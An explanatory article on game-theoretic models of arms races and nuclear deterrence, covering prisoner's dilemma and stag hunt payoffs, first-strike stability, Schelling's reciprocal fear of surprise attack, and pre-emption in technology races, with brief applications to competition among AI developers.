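# First-mover advantage and deterrence in arms-race games: when rivals race for a weapon and when mutual destruction holds them back

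## What is the difference between racing for a weapon and being deterred from using it?

An arms race is a competition between rivals to acquire more or better weapons, or to acquire them sooner. Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to suffer for it. The Cold War had both. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but neither fired one at the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has models of both racing and deterrence. Strategists developed these models for nuclear weapons, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply them to the companies and states competing to build the most capable systems.

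A state first decides whether to acquire a weapon (the build decision) and later whether to attack or coerce someone with it (the use decision). These are separate games, each with its own payoffs, so rivals can race to build a weapon and then be deterred from using it.

### The same weapon in two games

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, uses small numbers to illustrate both racing and deterrence. Suppose a nuclear arsenal costs 1 to build, and a state that gets one before its rival can take 2 from that rival. If both build, they reach a standoff, and each has spent 1 and gained nothing. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

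| Build decision (prisoner's dilemma) | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A's best response is the choice that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Building is A's best response either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both sides to build. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both sides would do better if neither built, when each would get 0 instead of −1.

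Suppose both sides now have arsenals and a second-strike capability, meaning that each can retaliate with unacceptable damage after an attack. A first strike would destroy some of the other side's weapons but not all.

| Use decision (stag hunt) | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B refrains, A does best to refrain too, because an attack would bring retaliation worth −2. If B strikes, A does better to strike as well, because that blunts B's attack and leaves A with −4 instead of −5. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts but lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. Some papers call this game a coordination game, an assurance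 game or a trust dilemma.

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced the difference between the two games to motive. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to abandon restraint, while players in a stag hunt have only defensive ones. The payoffs in the tables fit this distinction. The defensive reason is what a side saves by moving when its rival also moves, which is 1 point in both the build and use decisions. The offensive reason is what a side gains by moving when its rival holds still, which is +1 in the build decision and −2 in the use decision.

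First-mover advantage is the gain from acquiring a weapon before a rival does. In the table for the build decision, a side gets 1 if it acquires the weapon first and −2 if its rival does. First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking first once both sides are armed. In the table for that decision, a side gets −2 if it attacks first and −5 if its rival does. Both gaps are 3 points, but only the first produces a race, because building first is better than the 0 each side gets from mutual restraint, while attacking first is worse.

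The two games are also connected, because the weapon's value depends on what a state can do with it. The prize of 2 in the first table exists only because a state with the sole arsenal can make or threaten a safe first strike (an attack after which the attacker suffers no unacceptable damage). Once the rival can retaliate, the prize is gone and the cost of 1 remains. Deterrence in the second game therefore does nothing to stop the race in the first, and may even speed it up, since the lagging side wants its own means of retaliation.

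### Harmony and deadlock

Small changes in the payoffs turn the build decision into a different game. Let the arsenal cost 3 and still win only 2:

| Harmony | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

Restraint is now the best response whatever the rival does, so nobody needs a treaty. The decision whether to use a weapon can also take this form. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that if retaliatory forces were perfectly secure, striking first would not reduce the damage a side would suffer, so each side would refrain even if it expected an attack. Real forces are never perfectly secure, so the paper treats nuclear deterrence as a stag hunt.

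Deadlock is the opposite case. Put the cost back to 1, and let the programme bring each builder a benefit of 2 that has nothing to do with the rival, such as prestige or leverage over third countries:

| Deadlock | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

Both sides build the weapon, and both prefer this to mutual restraint. An observer would see the same behaviour as in a prisoner's dilemma, but neither side would gain from an arms-control treaty.

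Telling the games apart requires all four cells of the payoff table, and governments have not always filled them in. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered three cases: Britain alone built a line, Russia alone did, or both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore recommended the railway. It left out the case in which neither side built, which Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis. The three cases establish the defensive reason to build, but without the fourth nobody could say whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would have wanted to build even if Russia promised not to, or in a stag hunt, where a believable Russian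 promise would have been enough for Britain to hold back.

People can also agree on the possible outcomes but disagree about the payoff of one of them. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time. The programme's advocates expected catastrophe if that happened. The two sides disagreed about the payoff from refraining while the rival builds, and Jervis regards fear of this outcome as the strongest driver of such competition.

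All these tables describe a single round. If the same players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis analyses this repeated game much as he does a stag hunt.

### Choosing between two equilibria

The payoffs in a stag hunt don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) compares several theories of how one is selected. In its version of the game, any number of players each choose between a safe strategy with a fixed payoff and a risky one that pays more the more people choose it. (Striking is not quite safe in that sense, since it pays −2 or −4 in the table above, but the pair of equilibria is the same.) One of the theories comes from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance. In a symmetric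 game with two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one that pays more on average if the other player is equally likely to make either choice.

For the use decision, refraining then has an expected payoff of (0 − 5)/2 = −2.5, and striking has one of (−2 − 4)/2 = −3. Restraint is risk-dominant, though by a small margin. If a side believes its rival will attack with probability q, its expected payoff is −5q from refraining and −2(1 − q) − 4q = −2 − 2q from striking, so striking is better only when q is above two thirds.

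Suppose next that missiles become more accurate, so that an attacker who strikes a rival who is holding still loses only 0.5 to retaliation. The game is still a stag hunt, and both sides still like mutual restraint best. But restraint is now the riskier choice, even though neither side's intentions have changed. If the rival is equally likely to strike or hold still, striking has an average payoff of −2.25, compared with −2.5 for holding still. Striking is now the better choice once the probability that the rival attacks exceeds one third, down from two thirds.

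The probability q depends on what each side thinks the other is thinking, and changes in it can reinforce themselves. Jervis notes that even though all the hunters want the stag, a hunter might doubt his companions because one of them may not understand the situation, may be unable to control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or may himself distrust a third man. Voicing these doubts makes the others more suspicious and gives everyone more reason to run. Thomas Schelling's models of surprise attack start from the same self-reinforcing suspicion.

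### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither gains by building more or faster. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, treats these as the two conditions that make up strategic stability between nuclear-armed adversaries.

Racing for a weapon and being deterred from using it depend on different facts about weapons. Jervis separated two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar the other side spends on forces for attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to attack or to wait with existing forces, which affects how dangerous a crisis is. He thought the answers to both were reassuring for nuclear weapons. Attacking was senseless because the victim would destroy the attacker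 in return, and a state could protect its retaliatory force for much less than its rival would have to spend to threaten it. Neither side therefore had a purely military reason to match the other's increases.

History fits the part of the argument about striking better than the part about building. Some American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union was building up to make its forces survivable and expected it to stop once they were, but it went on building through the 1970s. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, replies that Soviet motives were more complex, and that a secure second strike was necessary but not sufficient for the build-up to end. Arbatov (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that without negotiated limits, deterrence itself fuels an endless arms race.

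Part of this disagreement is about words. Acton uses both terms only for behaviour caused by fear of a rival's first strike, which he thinks operates on different timescales. Within hours, that fear may lead a state to put its forces on alert, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister expected a Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, it may lead a state to move missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had learned that the Americans had studied a first-strike plan the summer before. Over years, it leads to new weapons. On Acton's definition, whatever the Soviet Union built for other reasons does not count as arms-race instability. The wider definition suits a payoff table better, because the table shows whether a state gains by building weapons, but not its motive. On the wider definition, the superpowers of the 1970s had a good deal of crisis stability and little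 arms-race stability.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose two states keep to a well-monitored freeze on building weapons. Neither gains by breaking it, because the other would match any breach. But if all their missiles stand unprotected in the open, each state in a crisis has to fire its missiles or risk losing them on the ground. Acton regards forces that can survive a first strike as necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, since panic, bad advice or a garbled message can also make a leader believe that an attack is on its way.

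### Two ways in which a weapon can destroy its user

In the use decision above, the attacker suffers because the victim retaliates. To retaliate, the victim needs surviving weapons and the will to fire them, and an attacker may hope to take away either. A weapon can also ruin its user directly if its effects reach everyone.

Nuclear winter is the best-studied candidate. Smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and reduces sunlight and rainfall around the world, so harvests fail in the attacker's country too. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, argued that an attack by either Russia or the United States could be suicidal for this reason. They calculated that even a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities could lower temperatures below those of the Little Ice Age.

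Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, asked how many nuclear weapons a state could use before it did itself unacceptable damage, even if nobody retaliated. They chose assumptions that favoured the attacker: every weapon hits its target, and no fallout reaches the attacker's territory. They studied the United States in detail because it is rich and has enough farmland to feed itself without trade. They estimated that smoke grows with the square root of the number of weapons, because the first bombs would hit the densest cities, so 100 weapons would make about 12 per cent as much smoke as 7,000. They concluded that using more than about 100 weapons would do unacceptable harm to even the best-placed attacker's own society.

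The figure is less certain than it appears. What counts as unacceptable is a judgement, and the climate science is in dispute (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the larger uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in the effects on ecosystems and societies. It warns that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain. The square-root rule is part of the uncertainty about fires and smoke. A leader who doubts the science will also feel little restraint from it, even if it is correct.

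The logic does not depend on the climate estimates or on how a victim might respond. Let V be the value of success, D the damage from failure, I the cost of acting, and π the probability that acting succeeds safely. A state with no armed rival should act only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero. With V = 2 and I = 1 from the build decision, and D = 50, the condition becomes 52π > 51, so π must be above 98.1 per cent. The state should therefore not act if the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent.

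A rival can also lead a state to build a weapon that it would not build alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* recalls the fear, during the building of the atomic bomb, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Calculations before the test showed that the probability was small. If it had been 2 per cent, with the numbers above, a state without a rival would have stopped. A state whose rival was going ahead regardless would have faced that risk whatever it did. Assuming that a second bomb added no further risk, it would have got −2 by building and −2.96 by abstaining. This is again a stag hunt, and the essay argues that the AI race can take the same form.

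For the case where the harm is certain and total, a commenter on the essay proposed a "Doomsday" table in which any strike brings both sides the same enormous loss. Restraint is then never worse than striking, and is better whenever the rival also refrains. Striking first doesn't reduce the loss, so fear of attack gives no reason to pre-empt, unlike in games where a first strike can weaken the retaliation. A sole owner who cannot use the weapon without dying also can't collect the prize of 2, unless it can convince its rival that it might use the weapon anyway. Without that threat, building lowers its payoff by 1 and gains nothing, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game, in which each side does best by not building.

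## When does the threat of retaliation remove the reason to strike first?

A doomsday weapon would ruin its user whatever the victim did. But retaliation can fail, and an attacker who can make sure it fails can strike first safely.

### Weapons that survive an attack

The RAND strategist Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." A count of each side's weapons before the war doesn't measure that ability. He thought it dangerous to believe, as many Western writers did in the 1950s, that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to keep the peace.

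The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that Soviet aggression would still be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the example assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He put the chance of a bomber surviving the attack aimed at it at about one in a million, even if the bombers stood at separate bases in very strong shelters.

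A retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles. It had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive the first strike, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered. If a weapon had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, only a third of the force would clear all five. Measures that helped with one hurdle could make another harder. Missile submarines were hard to find, but an attacker could cut them off by destroying communication centres, and their small missiles had little room for decoys. Civil defence could also weaken retaliation. Wohlstetter estimated that killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons if the city had no shelters, but about 60 if it had strong ones.

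Wohlstetter's figures for unprotected bombers contradict Jervis's later view that a retaliatory force is cheaper to protect than to threaten. A squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could destroy it cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Wohlstetter had in mind bombers on an open airfield, which are cheaper to destroy than the submarines at sea that Jervis had in mind.

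Some weapons are useful only for striking first. When Wohlstetter was writing, the United States was preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close to the Soviet Union and, according to press reports, without bomb-resistant shelters. The missiles were unlikely to survive a surprise attack but would have been very effective for launching one. Wohlstetter warned that such a force looks like preparation for a first strike, and so tends to provoke war rather than deter it.

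### How sure must an attacker be?

The condition for acting alone, πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, also applies to a first strike. V is now the value of disarming the rival, D the damage from retaliation, I the cost of the attack, and π the probability that the attack destroys the rival's weapons before they can be fired. Suppose that a side which waits keeps the peace and gets 0. Moving the costs to the other side gives πV > I + (1 − π)D, and dividing by π gives the strike threshold:

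V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this formula for a nuclear standoff, as a contrast to a model of the AI race. A side gains by striking only if the prize is worth more than the threshold. With I = 1:

| Chance of disarming the rival (π) | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
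| 0.99 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

More destructive retaliation always raises the threshold, the prize that would justify an attack, but the effect almost vanishes when the attacker's chance of success, π, is close to 1. Doubling the damage raises the threshold by 100 at π = 0.5, but by only 1 at π = 0.99. At π = 0.99, making retaliation ten times as destructive would raise the threshold from 2 to about 11. Increasing the chance of retaliation from 1 per cent to 10 per cent would raise it slightly more.

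Solving the formula for π gives the confidence an attacker needs, π > (I + D)/(V + D). With D = 100 and a prize of 10, the attacker needs a 92 per cent chance of complete success. Wohlstetter said that expecting uncertainty alone to deter confuses the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker chooses the time and can study the defender's weak points. The defender may not know how accurate the attacker's missiles are, but that does not restrain the attacker.

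The weakest assumption is that waiting is worth 0. Wohlstetter described deterrence as a matter of comparative risks. Soviet leaders might face defeat in a peripheral war, revolts that spread from their satellites into Russia, or an American attack they believed was coming. A first strike could then look like the smaller risk even if retaliation were likely. If R is the expected loss from waiting, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)D − R)/π. If a side sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will attack and do damage of 100, R is 20. At π = 0.5 the threshold falls from 102 to 62. At π = 0.9 it falls from 12 to −10, so the side would strike even if victory brought it nothing, because striking is safer than waiting.

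Part of that 20 per cent may come from the rival's fear of the side that is doing the calculation.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether rational players could fall into a spiral in which each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to strike first. He developed the answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would rather nobody fired, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot for the same reason.

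Schelling rejected the method of adding up a player's fears about a rival: the chance that he wants to attack, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. Each chance has to be guessed separately because nothing connects it to the others, and the player stops adding them only when he loses patience.

He therefore started from a single source of danger on each side, the probability that a player attacks when it shouldn't, through madness, mechanical error or a mistaken view of the payoffs. Both players know both probabilities. In the stag hunt between two armed sides, for example, mutual restraint brings 0, striking alone −2, striking together −4, and being struck while holding back −5.

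Suppose each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. A's expected payoff is −1 if it holds back and −2.4 if it strikes, so it holds back. B makes the same calculation and also holds back. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to think B will strike out of fear, and its estimate of the chance that B attacks stays at 20 per cent.

However, if B's chance of attacking by mistake is above two thirds, A does better to strike. B expects this, so B strikes too. The risk of war therefore either stays at its initial level or jumps to certainty. Schelling had expected the two probabilities to compound each other, but found that in this game they do not.

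The limit of two thirds comes from comparing two mistakes. Attacking a rival who would have held still costs 2 points, the difference between 0 and −2. Waiting for a rival who does attack costs 1 point, the difference between −4 and −5. Striking pays only when the odds of an attack are worse than 2 to 1. The same rule shows how a larger first-strike advantage shrinks the margin:

| Situation | Strike alone | Both strike | Struck while refraining | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
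|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | −2 | −4 | −5 | 2/3 |
| Rival's forces easier to destroy | −0.5 | −4 | −5 | 1/3 |
| Own forces easier to destroy | −2 | −4 | −8 | 1/3 |
| Both sides' forces easier to destroy | −0.5 | −4 | −8 | 1/9 |
| Lone attacker escapes unharmed | 0 | −4 | −8 | 0 |

Once the limit falls below one half, striking is the risk-dominant choice. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both sides in every row but the last, where a side that strikes alone does equally well. In that row, any doubt about the rival's restraint is enough to make striking the better choice. Wohlstetter compared such a situation to a gun duel in a Western, where a man who shoots first is unhurt and a man who waits has little hope of surviving. If striking alone left a side better off than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

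Schelling also let the players move in turn, with a new chance of a mistaken attack on each turn. The all-or-nothing result held, but small risks added up. A 10 per cent chance per turn gives a 52 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack over seven turns, so a player who looks far enough ahead may decide to strike first rather than wait.

A state can even be safer without the ability to surprise its rival. In one of Schelling's examples, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. One side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the other has 60 per cent. The steadier side does better by striking, the other foresees this and strikes too, and both get 0. If the steadier side couldn't attack by surprise, it would wait, and could expect 0.08. Schelling concluded that it may be worth paying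 to improve a rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one can't afford a lock, the other should buy it for him.

The spiral does appear among people who react to fear without calculating. Suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of striking unprovoked, and adds 0.8 of a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both probabilities rise from 5 per cent to 9, then to 12.2, and eventually settle at 25. Schelling modelled nervousness this way, with a probability of attack that rises with fright, and asked how a rational player could decide to do something "somewhat more probably" than before.

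Imperfect warning systems can make the fear of attack escalate even between rational players. *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A side that fears attack more has reason to act on weaker alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and reason to do the same. Wohlstetter saw a similar trade-off in alertness, dispersal and mobility, which help forces survive a deliberate attack but raise the risk of accidental war. American bombers partly avoided this problem because they could take off on an ambiguous warning and would turn back unless ordered to continue. Commanders had no reliable way to recall a missile, so they would need much clearer evidence before launching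 one. Forces that can survive an attack without launching on warning avoid much of this problem.

### A first-strike advantage without a reason to strike

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, showed that a first-strike advantage is not enough to make a crisis unstable. In the usual account, even a successful first strike can't save the attacker from terrible retaliation, but attacking may still seem the least of evils if going first has some advantage and war looks likely enough. Powell studied games that are completely stable despite such advantages, and identified four general conditions that ensure stability.

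The payoffs above illustrate this possibility if a side can also end the crisis by giving up the disputed territory, for a payoff of −1. Striking yields at most −2, so conceding is better than striking however likely an attack seems. If a side believes it will be attacked with probability q, holding firm has an expected payoff of −5q, so it holds firm when q is below one fifth and concedes when q is above it. It never attacks, even though striking first is still 3 points better than being struck first.

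The example holds only if the concession arrives in time and is less bad than war. Leaders who expect the concession to bring down their own state might value it at −5, and then a first strike is again the least bad option once the chance of attack exceeds two thirds. Wohlstetter's worry about Soviet leaders facing revolt concerned this payoff.

A rival may also exploit a state's willingness to concede. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) distinguishes two patterns. If the losses from conflict are small and going first has a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive when the other does, as in Schelling's spiral. Otherwise, each side has a reason to back down when the other is tough, as in the game of chicken, where a driver swerves if he is sure the other won't. Greater losses from war can move two states from one pattern to the other, and the paper finds that the probability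 of conflict does not always fall as those losses rise.

States can create a risk of nuclear war without choosing a nuclear strike. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models two states disputing an asset that neither values enough to launch a deliberate first strike over. They may still fight for it with conventional forces, and the fighting carries a risk of nuclear war. Schelling's first game took the chance of a mistaken attack as given, but in this model the states' own military moves can raise it. A secure second strike therefore does not by itself make a conventional crisis safe.

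### When more weapons make peace harder

If retaliation deters, more weapons on both sides should make peace safer. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) tested this reasoning in a model where two armed groups choose between peace and attack in every period. Peace brings a benefit and lets the game continue, while an attack by either side starts a war.

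Let F be the payoff of a side that attacks first, W its payoff if both attack together, and S its payoff if it suffers a surprise attack. Under complete information, where both sides know exactly what peace is worth, lasting peace is possible if its value is at least F. W and S don't matter, because a side that expects peace doesn't fear attack. More weapons on both sides lower F and so make peace easier to sustain. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, but the players don't have to choose it.

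Now suppose that each side makes its own estimate of what peace is worth, and that the two estimates differ very slightly. A side with a very low estimate will attack whatever it expects from its rival. A side with a slightly higher estimate has to consider that the rival may have seen a very low one, so it may attack as well, and this reasoning continues up the scale. At the point where a side is undecided, it thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. It therefore sees an even chance of attack, which is the assumption behind risk dominance. Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that this holds even as the errors become vanishingly small. For two equal sides, peace survives only if

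F − (value of peace) + (W − S) < 0.

The reason to attack a peaceful rival is the difference between F and the value of peace, and the reason to attack an aggressive one is W − S. These are the offensive and defensive motives that Jervis described. With the original payoffs the sum is −2 − 0 + 1 = −1, so peace survives. The model also shows that calculating players can fall into Schelling's spiral without false alarms. They can stop worrying about what the other fears only if they know each other's probabilities of attack, as the players in Schelling's first game did.

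More weapons lower F, which weakens the reason to strike first, but they may lower S by even more, which makes waiting more frightening. Invented figures, with peace always worth 0, show how the effect can reverse twice.

| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | F + W − S | Peace under complete information | Peace when each side is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
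| More | −2 | −4 | −8 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Enough to destroy everything | −20 | −21 | −22 | −19 | Yes | Yes |

The paper suggests that semi-automatic guns may belong in the middle row and nuclear weapons in the last, which would reconcile the long peace between the superpowers with the civil wars that small arms have fuelled in Africa. These cases motivated the model, so they are not a test of it. The published article, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), keeps the finding that additional weapons can first help and then hurt, or the reverse.

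The favourable result for nuclear weapons assumes that they would survive a first strike, which Wohlstetter would have questioned. In the model, the gap between W and S is smallest when stocks are very large, because the destruction is then nearly the same whoever starts the war. But if a surprise attack could destroy either side's enormous arsenal on the ground, the side that waits may lose everything while the attacker escapes, as in the gun duel. The last row therefore describes weapons that are both very destructive and able to survive an attack, and it is their ability to survive that removes the fear of waiting.

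Unequal strength can make peace easier when each side is unsure of the other, because the weaker side gains little by attacking first and the stronger has little to fear from waiting. For peace to hold between unequal sides, each must value peace above F, and the product of their margins over F must exceed the product of their defensive motives, W − S. In the middle row of the table, the margins multiply to 2 × 2 = 4 and the defensive motives to 4 × 4 = 16, so there is no peace. Suppose one side becomes much stronger, so that its margin falls to 1 and its defensive motive to 0.5, while the weaker side's become 6 and 1. The products are now 6 and 0.5, and peace holds. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. Under complete information, where fear plays no part, more inequality only makes attacking more tempting for the stronger side.

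Schelling observed that if a state needs a certain number of missiles to survive an enemy strike, a high limit on missiles may be safer than a low one, contrary to ordinary disarmament reasoning. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Under a limit of 20 per side, an attacker that fires all its missiles leaves the victim with 10 on average. If the attacker has secretly built another 60, it can aim four at each target and leave the victim with an average of 1.25. Under a limit of 200, an attacker with the same 60 hidden missiles would leave the victim with 85. Wohlstetter similarly argued that an agreement on small and vulnerable forces is very hard to police, because a violator could gain an overwhelming advantage by hiding even a few weapons.

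## When does a weapon that can be used safely make rivals race for it?

Wohlstetter and Schelling studied rivals who already had their weapons. A weapon's value depends on how it can be used, so it is easiest to work out first whether rivals would use it, and then whether they would build it.

### A race in two stages

In this game, whose figures are invented for illustration, two unarmed states each decide whether to race for a new weapon. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 2. The first to get the weapon can exploit its lead by attacking or threatening its rival, but only while the rival cannot retaliate. Doing so raises its own payoff by 10 and lowers the rival's by 10. Let p be the chance that the holder can exploit its lead before the rival gains the means to retaliate.

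If its rival can't retaliate, a state that holds the weapon uses it and gains 10. If the rival can retaliate with damage of 100, the holder does better by not using it, and gains nothing. When the states decide whether to build, each therefore expects to gain 10p from being first and lose 10p from being second. If both race, each is equally likely to be first, so the expected gains and losses cancel out and each is left with the cost of 2.

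| Build decision | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −10p, 10p − 2 |
| **A races** | 10p − 2, −10p | −2, −2 |

If B refrains, A gains by racing when 10p − 2 > 0. If B races, A does better by racing too when −2 > −10p. Both conditions simplify to p > 0.2. Below that threshold, abstaining is the dominant strategy, and above it the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of exploiting the lead (p) | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Game |
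|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | Harmony |
| 0.3 | 1 | −3 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.9 | 7 | −9 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

These payoffs don't include the damage of 100 from retaliation. If it were 1,000, the holder would still refrain whenever the rival could retaliate, and the states would race in the same cases. Destructive power does affect the prize, since a weapon that does little harm won't coerce anyone. A prize and loss of 20 would lower the limit from 0.2 to 0.1. But if p is zero, no prize is large enough to make the states race. And a weapon that can already destroy a rival's cities probably gains little coercive value from more destructive power.

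Starting a race and joining one have the same limit only because the loss is as large as the gain. If the winner still gained 10 but the loser lost 20, a state would join a rival's race once p passed 0.13, but would not start one until p passed 0.2. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, in which each state races only if it expects its rival to.

### The monopoly window

The value of p depends on how long the monopoly window lasts and how quickly the holder can use it. Suppose the holder needs a year to turn its lead into a gain, and each month the rival has the same chance of gaining the means to retaliate. Then p is 0.78 if the window lasts four years on average, 0.37 if it lasts one year, and 0.14 if it lasts six months. Racing is worthwhile only if the average window is longer than about seven and a half months.

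A country may still be able to use its weapon safely after a rival builds its first bomb, because it may be able to destroy a small arsenal on the ground. The United States had a nuclear monopoly only from 1945 to 1949, but Bostrom (2019) notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that strategists widely credit the stability of the Cold War to the secure second-strike forces that both superpowers had by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans leaned much more toward pre-emption in a crisis.

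*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to Hunter Ash, a commentator who claims that building AGI (AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks) and using it are the same action, so there is no separate decision to use it. In the two-stage game, this would put p close to 1, because the holder would need no time to exploit its lead.

So far the state left behind has paid nothing for its eventual means of retaliation. That may be realistic if it has other weapons or a well-armed ally. Suppose instead that it must pay 2 to catch up. If it stays unarmed, the window never closes and it loses 10 for certain. If it catches up, its expected loss is 10p plus the 2 it paid, so catching up is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.8.

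This changes the game even when p is too low for any state to want to start a race. At p = 0.1, racing alone still has a payoff of −1. But a state that expects its rival to race gets −2 by racing as well, and −3 by waiting and catching up later. The harmony game therefore becomes a stag hunt. An unarmed state facing an armed one wants to build because mutual destruction keeps two armed states from attacking each other.

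### Moving early for fear of coming second

In the two-stage game, rivals decide whether to build at a single moment. Real rivals also choose when to act, and fear of coming second can make them act too soon. Economists worked out how this happens among firms adopting a new technology whose price falls over time. They use "pre-emption" to mean investing before a rival, which doesn't imply that anyone expects an attack. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms, the threat of pre-emption leaves the first to adopt no better off than the second.

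*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) gives figures for the two-firm case from which the adoption dates can be calculated. A firm earns 440 a year while it alone has the technology and 300 a year once both have it. The technology's price starts at 20,000 and falls at a continuous rate of 24 per cent a year, and the firms discount future money at 10 per cent.

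A firm that was sure of going first would wait until year 11.4, when further delay would begin to lose more profit than it saved on the price. Its rival would follow in year 13.0. The leader would earn 611 and the follower 577, both discounted to the start. But the follower could earn more by investing just before year 11.4 and making the other firm wait until year 13.0. The other firm, foreseeing this, would invest earlier still. The first investment therefore comes forward to year 10.1, when leading also earns only 577. The leader pays about 36 per cent more for the technology than it would have in year 11.4, which eliminates the advantage of going first.

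Adding a third competitor can delay the first investment. If each firm earns only 150 a year once three have the technology, firms compete hard to be second. The second investment then comes so early that the first firm would have too little time alone with the technology to justify investing before the others. Two firms therefore invest together in about year 11.0, almost a year later than the first investment when there are only two firms.

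A firm gains by pre-empting its rival because the rival, seeing that it has lost, waits for a lower price before adopting. If firms had to fix their dates in advance, moving slightly earlier would bring only a slightly longer monopoly. A state beaten to a weapon, however, has reason to hurry because it wants the means to retaliate. Its haste shortens the leader's monopoly and reduces the gain from pre-empting. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if this gain is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late. So in this model too, rivals have less reason to rush when they expect the follower to catch up quickly.

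Rivals can delay even when moving first would be very profitable. In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) assumed that each firm is slightly unsure whether the other can go first or only imitate. If a firm lets the earliest profitable date pass, its rival may conclude that it is an imitator and stop hurrying. A capable firm can therefore gain by waiting so that its rival mistakes it for an imitator.

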